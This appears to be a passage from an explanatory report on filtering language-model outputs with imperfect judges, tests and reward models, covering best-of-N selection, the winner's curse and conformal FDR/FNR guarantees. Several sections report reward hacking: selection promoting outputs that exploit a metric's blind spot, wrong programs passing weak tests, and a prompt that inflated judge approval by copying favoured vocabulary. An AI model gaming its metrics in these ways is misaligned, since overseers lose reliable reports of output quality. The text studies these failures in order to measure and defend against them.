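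All the OSVerify results concern mathematics, where a single wrong step can invalidate a whole solution. An essay or advice may have several faults and still be worth reading, and it is less clear what "substantial" would mean there. Software is closer to mathematics in this respect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tested a system called EVIDENT on 200 warnings about possible bugs, 40 of them real. For each warning, a language model prepares a test setup around the suspicious code, and a conventional analysis program then tries to rule the error out. With GPT-5.5, the system removed 102 of the 160 false alarms and kept all 40 real bugs, which gives a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 36%. Most of the remaining false alarms were kept because the analysis program could not prove that the code was safe, even when the code it analysed included the relevant safety checks.

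## What happens when many candidates are generated and only the best-scoring are promoted?

Generating more candidates is often easier than building a better filter, and it raises the chance that at least one is good. At the running example's base rate of 5%, ten candidates include a good one 40% of the time, and 100 almost always do. But extra candidates do not make the filter better at picking out the good ones.

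### The precision ceiling

Iyengar's paper on voting judges also contains an exact formula for this limit, as part of a planning method called SPLIT. Suppose each candidate for a task has probability *a* of being both good and accepted, and probability *s* of being accepted, whether good or bad. In the running example, *a* is 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.04, and *s* is 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 0.23.

The system generates *N* candidates and hands over one of those that pass, chosen at random. This is equivalent to checking them one by one and taking the first that passes. For the third candidate to be the one taken, and to be good, the first two must fail, which has probability (1 − *s*)², and the third must be good and accepted, which has probability *a*. Adding up the same product for every position gives the chance that the selected candidate is good:

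*S* = *a* + *a*(1 − *s*) + … + *a*(1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1) = (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

The first factor, *a*/*s*, is the filter's precision, which is 17.4% here. The second is the chance that at least one candidate passes. Generating more candidates brings the second factor closer to 1 but doesn't change the first, so *S* cannot exceed the precision.

| Candidates | At least one is good | Selected one is good | Selected one is bad | None passes |
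|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% | 19% | 77% |
| 3 | 14% | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| 10 | 40% | 16% | 77% | 7% |
| 100 | 99% | 17% | 83% | 0% |

Increasing the number of candidates from ten to 100 adds about one percentage point of good answers and six points of bad ones. A reviewer who reads every candidate that passes, rather than just one, finds more good answers with 100 candidates, but still has to read an average of 5.75 candidates to find each good one.

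The ceiling matters less when the FPR is tiny and the number of candidates, *N*, is small. Iyengar shows that the loss is at most *N* times the FPR, compared with a filter that never passes a bad candidate. With an FPR of 0.1% and ten candidates, the loss is at most one percentage point.

The formula applies to one task and assumes independent candidates, so extra attempts help less if they produce near-duplicates. Differences in difficulty between tasks matter even more. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems tested.

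### Why weaker models cannot simply try again

Stroebl and colleagues examined whether a weak model could match a strong one by trying until its output passed a filter, and they argue that this approach has a ceiling. They used two collections of short Python programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, with the original unit tests as the filter. To judge whether programs were actually correct, they used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have many more tests for the same tasks. For example, one program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted each of them to an integer. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

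Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. Among programs that passed the original tests, a larger share failed the extended tests when the model was weaker, and more attempts do not reduce that share. If a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's passing programs are, the weak model can never catch up by resampling. Many of the models were in this position relative to GPT-4o, which was then among the strongest. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. The wrong programs that passed also tended to be less readable than the correct ones, for instance by ignoring the requested naming style.

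Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a penalty to errors. A correct program scored 1, a wrong program that passed incurred a penalty between 0 and 8, and finding no passing program scored 0. They did not penalize the number of attempts. When the penalty for an error was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was to make no attempts.

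Later attempts are worse because the easy tasks drop out, leaving mostly hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, in which 58% of tasks are easy and each program for them has an 87% chance of being correct. For the other 42%, the chance is 13%. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table tracks a task on which every earlier attempt failed.

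| Attempt | Chance that the task is easy | Chance that a passing program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 84% |
| 2 | 17% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 42% |
| Much later | 0% | 37% |

Without a human reviewer, the rule given earlier makes another attempt worthwhile only if a passing program would have more than a *C*/(1 + *C*) chance of being correct, where *C* is the penalty for an error. If *C* is 1, the threshold is 50% and the system should stop after two attempts. If *C* is 4, it should stop after one, and if *C* is 10, it should make none.

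The best number of attempts varied, however. Errors rose much more slowly for the Code Llama models, so many more attempts were worthwhile when errors did little harm.

### A new generator needs a new measurement

Iyengar checked these results in 2026, mostly by reanalysing the programs released by Stroebl and colleagues. On HumanEval, the tests' false positive rate correlated almost perfectly with the model's ability, rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The ordering was the same on CodeContests, a set of competition problems on which Iyengar reran the tests.

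The stronger models' higher FPRs are compatible with the earlier finding because the two measures differ. The FPR is the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues reported the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 85%, and the tests pass every correct program. With FPRs of 1.5% and 31%, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's. The strong model writes far fewer wrong programs, but a larger share of them pass, probably because they are closer to being right.

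A filter's FPR therefore can't be carried over from one model to the next. For metrics that give scores, the problem is partly calibration. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 reward models. With 16 of them, the stronger generator's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often than the weaker one's. Iyengar then adjusted the threshold so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, and the stronger generator's wrong answers passed more often with only nine, about what one would expect by chance. This adjustment isn't possible for a set of tests that returns only "pass" or "fail", because it has no threshold.

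SPLIT uses a small labelled trial, typically 32 candidates per task, to estimate how hard the tasks are and how often the filter errs. It then chooses how many candidates to generate, which models to use, and how much of the budget to use for checking. On tasks it had not seen, the best version for each setting came within 0.02 to 0.65 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule that Iyengar tested lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, because a single attempt by that model exceeded the smaller budgets.

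The best threshold also depends on the number of candidates. In a software repair test, an agent that generated one patch per issue solved 32.5% of issues without a filter. Discarding patches that an LLM judge scored below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because a rejected good patch had no replacement. SPLIT used no filter for one patch, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. But this comparison treats a wrong patch as no worse than no patch. If wrong patches do harm, filtering may be worthwhile even with a single candidate.

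The formula also suggests a way to save computing, which is to stop generating candidates once one passes. After that, more candidates cannot improve the chance that a randomly chosen passing one is good. On CodeContests, stopping at the first pass used 5% to 25% less computing and achieved nearly the same success. Using the saved computing on unsolved problems raised success by about half a point.

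### Choosing the highest score

If the metric gives scores, the system can select the highest-scoring candidate instead of a random one that passed. Iyengar shows that the ceiling then becomes the precision among the highest scores, which may be higher or lower than the filter's average precision. Selecting by Weaver, a score that combines many imperfect judges and reward models, gave a correct answer for 86% to 93% of the problems in MATH-500, compared with about 81% using the judges' verdicts. On GPQA's science questions, selecting by Weaver gave a correct answer for only about 43%, worse than a single judge call.

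Selection works only if the metric can distinguish candidates for the same task. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. A judge that produces such ties can still look accurate overall if it gives high scores to answers on easy tasks and low scores to answers on hard ones.

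Even a metric that ranks candidates well usually overestimates the quality of the winner. Every score reflects both quality and error, and the highest score probably includes an error that raised it. Economists and statisticians call this the winner's curse. Its size depends on the score's reliability, which *Decision System Engineering* (2026) defines as the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality.

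Suppose scores have an average of 50, a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.5, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed. On average, quality and error then each account for half of any candidate's distance from 50. The best-scoring of 100 candidates will score about 75, or 2.5 standard deviations above average, but its true quality will be only about 62.5.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Quality of the truly best candidate |
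|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 65 | 58 | 61 |
| 100 | 75 | 63 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 82 | 66 | 73 |
| 10,000 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

The winner's score exaggerates its true quality by about 8 points with ten candidates and 19 with 10,000, but that quality also keeps rising. Reddy and Karmakar (2026) prove in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* that, with errors of this kind, the gain from selection equals the gain from a perfect metric multiplied by the correlation between score and quality. Here the correlation is √0.5, or about 0.71, so it would take about 40 candidates to match what a perfect metric achieves with ten.

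*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the curse in a system that selects instructions instead of answers. A model repeatedly wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the system kept the best-scoring version if it beat the current one. When the system scored each version on the same 16 questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Rescoring the original and final versions on 64 fresh questions removed the bias in the reported gain on average, though a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points.

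Fresh measurements help because they don't repeat the chance errors that inflated the first scores. But a second metric that shares a systematic error with the first will repeat that error. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities where a statistical model predicts they will find work. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one, yet the usual method gave estimated employment gains of about 60%. They also constructed examples in which using separate data to choose and evaluate the policy doesn't remove the false gain, because both statistical models have systematic errors.

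### When heavier selection lowers quality

Ordinary noise in the metric makes selection less useful, but a blind spot can make it harmful. Suppose that, in the last example, one output in 1,000 is of a kind that the metric always scores highest, although its true quality is only 30. This hardly matters with few candidates, because such an output seldom turns up, but with many candidates one is promoted almost every time.

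| Candidates | Chance that a flawed output wins | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 57 |
| 100 | 10% | 59 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 30 |

As more candidates are generated, the winner's score keeps rising, but its quality rises and then collapses. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. Someone who checked 200 random outputs would have about an 82% chance of missing a flaw that appears in one in 1,000.

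A metric can overrate outputs even when nobody is trying to fool it. Reddy and Karmakar had an LLM judge score programs without running them, then picked the program it overrated most from each group of 32 written with no intent to fool it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge overrated the selected programs by 0.53 on average. It underrated programs by a model that had been asked to write subtly wrong code, mostly because that code was actually correct.

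A higher score can also reflect a change in style rather than better performance. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a revised prompt that raised the share of explanations a judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary the judge favoured, but did not make the system more precise at identifying defects.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, measured how often selection does harm, using 13 real reward models on five kinds of task with 32 candidate answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was better than average. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, the Python tasks with extended tests. The table lists the four exceptions with a clear loss.

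| Reward model | Best number of candidates | Loss from using 32 instead |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |

With the last three, a team would have done better to take a random program than to use the reward model at all.

Harmful selection was therefore uncommon, at least with up to 32 candidates. But a flaw that affects one answer in 1,000 would rarely appear in a pool of 32, and Gui and colleagues warn against extending a rising curve beyond the number of candidates tested. They also found that a check of the top scores predicted the failures only slightly better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, and the difference could be due to chance. The reward models that failed were those that ranked these programs badly overall.

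### When true quality keeps rising

Selecting with an imperfect metric is not always harmful. Wahi points out that a metric that adds the same error to every score still picks the best candidate. The outcome depends on whether the highest-scoring candidates are better than those just below them. Gui and colleagues prove that if average true quality never falls as scores rise, generating more candidates never lowers the expected quality of the selected candidate.

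They also work out what happens with different kinds of error, assuming that true quality has an upper limit:

| Errors in the score | Effect of more and more candidates |
|---|---|
| Normally distributed, independent of quality | quality keeps rising toward the limit |
| Somewhat more prone to extremes (a Laplace distribution) | quality rises to a plateau |
| Heavy-tailed, so that huge errors are not very rare | quality eventually returns to that of a random pick |
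| Normally distributed, but largest for the worst candidates | quality can fall below that of a random pick |

When scoring errors are normally distributed, a slightly larger error is much less likely than a slightly smaller one, so even a small advantage in quality helps a candidate reach the top. If huge errors are fairly common, an extreme score is mostly due to an extreme error and provides almost no information about quality.

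The last row may be the most relevant in practice. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored up to 10,000 answers per problem with six reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out. With few candidates the higher average wins, and with many the wider spread does. If both kinds of score are normally distributed, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

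*N* = exp((*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)² / (2(*σ*₂ − *σ*₁)²)),

where *μ*₁ and *σ*₁ are the average and standard deviation for correct answers, and *μ*₂ and *σ*₂ are those for wrong ones.

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, the crossover comes at about seven candidates. If it is 1.25, the crossover comes at about 3,000. Because a small error in measuring the spread can move the crossover so far, the formula is more useful for explaining the effect than for predicting the exact number.

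A good AUROC does not guarantee that picking the top-scoring candidate from a large pool will work well. If a correct answer outscores a wrong one for the same problem more than half the time, picking the higher-scoring of two candidates beats picking one at random, but picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 may not.

Heavier selection seems to work better with better judges. Reddy and Karmakar used two Claude models to choose among programs for MBPP tasks and compared their choices with the best available according to real tests. The programs chosen by the weaker judge, Haiku 4.5, achieved 84% of the best available quality with two candidates and 73% with 32. For the stronger judge, Sonnet 4.6, the figure fell from 86% to 82%, a drop that could be chance. These percentages are relative to the best available choice, so a drop does not mean that the chosen programs got worse. In a larger artificial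 programming test, a strong metric's choices were still improving at 4,096 candidates.

Reading the top 100 candidates instead of only the first gives a reviewer some protection against a blind spot, but that protection weakens as more candidates are generated. With the flaw that affects one output in 1,000, a pool of 1,000 candidates would put about one flawed output on the reviewer's list. A pool of 10,000 would put about ten there, and a pool of 100,000 would fill the list.

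## Can the filter's threshold be set with a statistical guarantee?

A team that has labelled some of its model's outputs can use them to choose a threshold that keeps an error rate under a set limit. The guarantee holds even when the metric is inaccurate, but it depends on correct labels and on new outputs resembling the labelled ones.

The limit can apply to either of two error rates. A cap on the false discovery rate (FDR) means that, on average, no more than, say, 10% of the outputs that pass are bad. A cap on the false negative rate (FNR) means that the filter discards no more than, say, 5% of the good outputs. Neither cap is much use alone, because a filter can meet an FDR cap by passing nothing and an FNR cap by passing everything. The choice between them depends on the consequences of each kind of error, discussed earlier. Broadly, an FDR cap suits outputs that people will use without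 checking, and an FNR cap suits outputs that a reliable reviewer will read.

### Capping the share of bad outputs

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, cap the FDR of language model outputs with a method called conformal selection, which works in four steps:

1. The team labels a set of outputs as good or bad and splits them at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. It uses the training set to build a predictor that scores how likely an output is to be good.
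3. It gives each new output a p-value by comparing its score with those of the bad calibration outputs.
4. A rule that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995 turns the p-values into a cut-off.

With *n* calibration outputs, the p-value of a new output is

*p* = (1 + number of bad calibration outputs that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1).

If an output has a small p-value, bad outputs rarely score as well. For *m* new outputs and an FDR target of *α*, the Benjamini-Hochberg rule finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is at most *αk*/*m*. It then selects the *k* outputs with the smallest p-values.

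For example, take 19 calibration outputs, five new outputs and a target of 20%. Four of the bad calibration outputs scored above 0.5, at 0.85, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.52.

| New output's score | Bad calibration outputs at or above it | p-value | Limit (*αk*/*m*) | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 | yes |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 | yes |
| 0.88 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 | yes |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.16 | yes |
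| 0.50 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | no |

The first output misses its own limit but still passes, because only the largest *k* that works matters, and that is 4.

The rule in effect estimates the share of bad outputs above each possible cut-off. One calibration output that scored at least 0.70 was bad. Adding 1 for caution gives 2 in 20, or half a bad output among the five new ones. Half of one output is 12.5% of the four selected, which is within the target. Selecting all five would give 25% by the same calculation, which is too high.

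Gui, Jin and Ren prove that the FDR stays at or below the target for any model and any predictor, as long as the new outputs are exchangeable with the calibration outputs. Outputs are exchangeable if their order carries no information, as when a team draws both sets at random from the same pool.

Conformal selection sets the cutoff in a ranked list but does not improve the ranking. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) applied it to molecules and found that 66.1% of those selected were good, compared with 65.7% when taking the same number of top-scoring molecules.

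### Why a small calibration set can select nothing

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), which an output gets if it scores higher than every bad calibration output. With 99 calibration outputs, that is 0.01. If there are 500 new outputs and the target is 10%, the limit of 0.1*k*/500 does not reach 0.01 until *k* is 50. The rule therefore selects either nothing or at least 50 outputs, such as 50 that score higher than every bad calibration output, or 100 that each score higher than all but at most one. If 40 outputs are excellent and the other 460 are very bad, the rule will normally select nothing.

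In general, the smallest possible selection is *m*/(*α*(*n* + 1)), rounded up. In the running example of 1,000 candidates, a filter with 99 calibration outputs and a 10% target would have to select at least 100 candidates or none. Only 50 of the candidates are good, so at least half of any such selection would be bad. The filter could meet the target only if it selected nothing at least 80% of the time. About 200 calibration outputs would allow a selection as small as 50.

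There is also a limit on how much any filter can pass. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that if a share *μ* of all outputs is bad and no more than a share *α* of the passed ones may be, the filter must discard at least

(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*).

If 95% of 1,000 candidates are bad and at most 10% of those passed may be bad, the filter must reject at least 94.4% and can pass only about 55. Even a perfect metric could not pass more, because there are only 50 good candidates and the target allows about five bad ones alongside them.

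Kotte also tested how often a guarantee is possible in practice, using six open models on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. The best method could certify 80 (11%) of the 716 combinations of model, data, confidence score and target, with targets between 5% and 20%. Most of the others failed because the models made too many mistakes to begin with.

### Results for trivia questions and chest X-rays

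Gui, Jin and Ren tested their method on 8,000 trivia questions answered by two models that are now several years old. Their predictor was a simple statistical model whose most useful inputs measured how closely 20 answers to the same question agreed. They repeated the test 500 times, with 500 new questions each time.

The average FDR stayed within the target throughout, but the share of good answers selected (the power) depended heavily on the model. About half of OPT-13B's answers were wrong, and at a 5% target the method selected almost none of the good ones. LLaMA-2-13B-chat was wrong less than a quarter of the time, and the method selected about half of its good answers at the same target. A few hundred labelled answers were enough for fairly high power.

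They compared this with the shortcut of asking the model how likely its answer was to be right and, for a 5% target, keeping answers rated above 95%. The shortcut exceeded the target because the models were overconfident. It also kept fewer good answers, because the models' ratings of their own answers predicted correctness less well than the predictor's score did.

In the second test, a model wrote reports on chest X-rays. The FDR again stayed within the target, though power was lower than for the trivia questions. Gui, Jin and Ren suggest that the task was harder and that the model had seen too few training examples.

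In both tests, software rather than people judged the outputs. An answer counted as good if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer (a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.3). For an X-ray report, a program called CheXbert extracted 14 findings from the report and from a radiologist's version, and at least 12 had to match, so a report could be wrong about two findings and still count as good. A 5% FDR by this standard doesn't mean that a radiologist would accept 95% of the reports, and Gui, Jin and Ren acknowledge that CheXbert and human readers can disagree.

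### Capping the share of good outputs lost

A team can limit the FNR using only the good outputs in its calibration set. It gives each one a suspicion score and sets the threshold high enough that few scores exceed it.

Nie and colleagues did this for OSVerify, their system that checks one alleged error at a time, with a rule from an earlier method called FactTest. They took 100 valid solutions to Putnam competition problems, sorted them by suspicion, and set the threshold at the score of the *k*th lowest. The filter rejects only solutions that score strictly higher. They chose the smallest *k* for which

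P(at least *k* of 100 good solutions score below the ideal threshold) ≤ 10%,

where the ideal threshold is the one that would reject exactly the permitted share of all good solutions.

For a 5% limit, *k* is 99, so the threshold is the second-highest score. It is too strict only if at least 99 of the 100 calibration solutions fall below the ideal threshold. Each has a 95% chance of falling below it, so the probability that at least 99 do is 3.7%. With *k* = 98, the probability of setting too strict a threshold would be 11.8%, just over the permitted 10%. For a 10% limit, *k* is 95.

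The next table shows the results when Nie and colleagues applied the thresholds to 50 other good solutions and 58 bad ones, using gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Voting means asking for 16 verdicts on the whole solution.

| FNR limit | Method | Good solutions lost | Bad solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Voting | 0 of 50 | 0 of 58 |
| 5% | OSVerify | 2 of 50 | 45 of 58 |
| 10% | Voting | 1 of 50 | 17 of 58 |
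| 10% | OSVerify | 3 of 50 | 47 of 58 |

Voting met the 5% limit by passing every solution, because at least two of the 100 calibration solutions had received 16 rejections out of 16 and the threshold had to be higher than any possible score. OSVerify met the same limit while rejecting 78% of the bad solutions. At the running example's base rate, a reviewer would still read about 5.4 candidates for each good one, because an FNR cap doesn't limit how many bad candidates pass.

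For 90% confidence, the rule needs at least 45 good outputs for a 5% limit and 230 for a 1% limit. If one candidate in 20 is good, finding 45 by labelling candidates at random would take about 900 labels. Nie and colleagues avoided this labelling by using official solutions. But these may differ in style from a model's good solutions, and the guarantee covers only outputs that resemble the calibration set.

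### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

An LLM judge can also decline to give a verdict when it is unsure. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses this to guarantee a minimum rate of agreement with people. A cheap model first judges which of two answers is better, and passes the pair to a stronger model if its confidence is too low. If the strongest model is also unsure, the system gives no verdict.

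The method depends on a good measure of confidence. Jung and colleagues found that judges greatly overestimate how often people will agree with them. On one set of chatbot answers, the probabilities that GPT-4-turbo gave its verdicts differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by an average of 22 percentage points. They therefore prompted the judge five times, each time with a few examples of a different person's preferences, and averaged the results. Confidence is low when these "simulated annotators" disagree. Measuring confidence this way reduced the gap to under 10 points.

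They set the confidence threshold by starting at the highest value and lowering it step by step. At each step, they count how often the accepted verdicts disagree with human labels and calculate how high the true disagreement rate might be. If 14 of 200 verdicts disagree, for instance, the observed rate is 7%, but the true rate could be about 10%. They stop before this upper estimate exceeds the limit.

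The system was tested 1,000 times, each time with a different random set of 500 calibration pairs. It used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, in that order. The last column of the table shows how often the agreement rate on new pairs reached the target. This should happen in at least 90% of the tests.

| Data and target | Method | Pairs with a verdict | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
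| Summaries, 90% agreement | Full system | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| | GPT-4-turbo, trusting its confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| | GPT-4-turbo, no safety margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% agreement | Full system | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| | GPT-4-turbo, trusting its confidence | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| | GPT-4-turbo, no safety margin | 60.9% | 54.4% |

The version with no safety margin used the lowest threshold that met the target on the calibration pairs. It missed the target on new pairs about half the time, as expected, because chance errors in the calibration set are as likely to make the judge look too good as too bad.

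GPT-4-turbo gave only 17.5% of the verdicts on chatbot answers, but prompting each judge five times still cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every pair. With one simulated annotator, the system cost about a third less than GPT-4-turbo and gave nearly as many verdicts.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) also sends uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation. It gave more verdicts than a system that could only abstain in those cases, and its error rate stayed within the target in every test.

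*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) warns that guarantees of agreement with people are not certificates of correctness. If people tend to prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, a judge with the same preference will meet the target. The cases that receive verdicts are also the easier ones. When Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions per pair, the majority choice had 90% support on pairs the system judged and 82% on those it declined.

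If the judge accepts or rejects single outputs instead of comparing two, its agreement with people can be as misleading as accuracy. When good outputs are rare, a judge that rejects everything will mostly agree with people. A team that wants few bad outputs among those that pass has to cap the error rate of the "pass" verdicts alone. A guarantee on the "false discovery rate" may not do this, since *SCOPE* (2026), another method for comparing pairs, uses that term for the share of all accepted verdicts that are wrong.

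### When the new outputs differ from the calibration set

An FDR guarantee can fail even if only the base rate changes. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, shows that if a share *p* of the calibration outputs is bad and a share *r* of the new ones, the FDR can approach

*r* × min(1, *α*/*p*).

The formula for the p-value counts bad calibration outputs but divides by the size of the whole calibration set, so a set with few bad outputs makes every new output look better than it should. With a 10% target, the false discovery rate (FDR) can reach 40% if 20% of the calibration outputs are bad but 80% of the new pool is. Teams can easily make this mistake by labelling equal numbers of good and bad outputs for calibration. If they then filter a pool that is 95% bad, the FDR can reach 19% with the same target.

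Dividing by the number of bad calibration outputs plus one, instead of *n* + 1, removes the problem, but it also raises the smallest possible p-value, so the filter is more likely to select nothing.

This correction also doesn't help if the new bad outputs score differently from the old ones. Suppose a team calibrates with 999 bad outputs, has 10,000 new ones to filter and sets a 10% target. The filter must then select at least 100 outputs or none. Suppose also that a new model produces 200 bad outputs with a flaw that the metric scores above everything in the calibration set, and that hardly any good outputs score as high. The filter will select those 200 and little else. With only 99 bad calibration outputs, the smallest selection would have been 1,000, and the filter would probably have selected nothing. A larger calibration set makes the filter better at finding a small group of good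 outputs, but also more likely to select a small group of bad ones that score well.

Such changes are likely whenever a team replaces its model, because a stronger model's wrong answers often score higher than a weaker model's, as Iyengar's tests showed. Choosing the wrong calibration set can also push the FDR above its target. In the molecular study, the FDR was 29.8% against a target of 10% when the calibration molecules were structurally similar to those used to train the predictor. The predictor made fewer mistakes on familiar molecules, so the calibration set contained few bad molecules with high scores. A team that calibrates on outputs used to develop its metric could have the same problem.

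Choi recommends labelling a random sample of the new pool. In one example, a team has 199 bad outputs from an old source and labels 100 new ones, of which 80 are bad. With another 500 outputs to filter and a 10% target, the filter must select at least 50 if it uses only the new labels. Adding the old bad outputs reduces that minimum to 15, but this is safe only if old and new bad outputs have similar scores. Choi also derives a correction for cases where the scores may differ, but it never selects anything that the new labels alone would exclude, so the old labels help only if the team has reason to believe the scores are similar.

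The guarantee survives some changes. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another. The system gave slightly fewer verdicts but still met its target more than 90% of the time. An FNR cap also holds when the base rate or the bad outputs change, because it depends only on the good outputs. It fails if the new good outputs look more suspicious than the old ones, as a proof by an unfamiliar method might.

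### When the labels are wrong

Label errors do the most damage when a bad calibration output with a high score is labelled good. In the example with five new outputs, if the bad calibration output that scored 0.85 had been labelled good, the last new output's p-value would fall from 0.25 to 0.20, and the filter would select all five. The opposite mistake makes the filter too strict. If two good calibration outputs with scores above 0.95 had been labelled bad, the filter would select none of the five.

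These errors are hard to avoid when even experts disagree, as the mathematicians who graded Aletheia's proofs did. Using an LLM judge to label the calibration set is riskier, because the predictor may make the same mistakes. If both rate a bad answer as good, it will have a high score and a "good" label, so the error will not show up in the calibration set.

*Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions* (2026) studies predictions whose true error nobody can observe, so a team has to label them with estimates. Unbiased estimates, whose errors cancel out on average, can still break the guarantee if they often put an output on the wrong side of the line between good and bad.

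Imperfect labels can still be used to test whether a model's overall failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small set of true labels to estimate a judge's true and false positive rates, then corrects for them when testing the model with a much larger set of the judge's labels. The test does not show which of the model's outputs are good.

### What a promise "on average" allows

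The FDR is an average over many imagined repetitions, each with a new calibration set and new outputs, but a team usually has only one calibration set. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) describes a related method that deletes doubtful claims from an answer until the rest is probably correct. The method's success rate was close to the target on average but varied between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, so a team that aimed for 90% could easily have ended up with 81%. The variation should shrink as the calibration set grows.

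Jung and colleagues deal with this by adding a confidence level. They guarantee that at least 90% of calibration sets will produce a threshold that meets the target. The FactTest rule provides the same kind of guarantee for lost good outputs. These guarantees require a more cautious threshold.

The average also includes the times when the filter selects nothing, which count as zero. In the molecular study, a better-matched calibration set gave an FDR of 13.9% for a 10% target, a difference that could be due to chance. But the method selected nothing in 67% of the trials, so in the remaining third, about 42% of the selected molecules were bad on average. A 10% cap on the FDR doesn't limit that figure, which is the one that matters to a reviewer who receives a selection.

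A cap for the whole pool can also hide large differences within it. If 90% of the selected outputs are easy cases with 5% errors, the other 10% could contain 55% errors and the overall error rate would still be 10%. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (2026) aims for a separate FDR cap for each group, as well as protection against wrong labels. Separate caps require knowing the groups beforehand and having enough labels in each.

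### Changing the target, or adding outputs later

The standard guarantee requires the team to choose the target before looking at the results. If the team selects nothing at a 10% target and then tries 15% and 20%, the guarantee doesn't cover the target the team settles on.

*Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (Zhu and Simeone, 2026) describes an alternative method that produces a series of possible selections, each with an estimate of its share of bad outputs. The user can choose any of them after seeing the whole series, which would suit a team with time to review exactly 100 outputs. The method uses e-values instead of p-values because e-values are a measure of evidence that remains valid when the user chooses the target after seeing the selections.

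The guarantee is weaker. On average, the true share of bad outputs divided by the estimated share is at most 1. If the estimate is always 10%, the true share could be zero half the time and 20% the other half. When the estimate varies, its average is only approximately an upper bound on the FDR.

When outputs arrive one at a time, a new output can reverse an earlier selection. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes*, give an example with a 10% target. The first output has a p-value of 0.1, which is exactly at the limit, so the rule selects it. The second has a p-value of 0.2. The limits for two outputs are 0.05 and 0.1, so running the rule again selects neither. By then, someone may already have used the first output.

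Liu and colleagues prevent such reversals by giving every position in the queue a fixed share of the error budget in advance. An output that misses the cut-off can still pass later, but the filter never withdraws one that has passed. The FDR stays within the target at every point, as long as the outputs keep coming from the same source as the calibration set.

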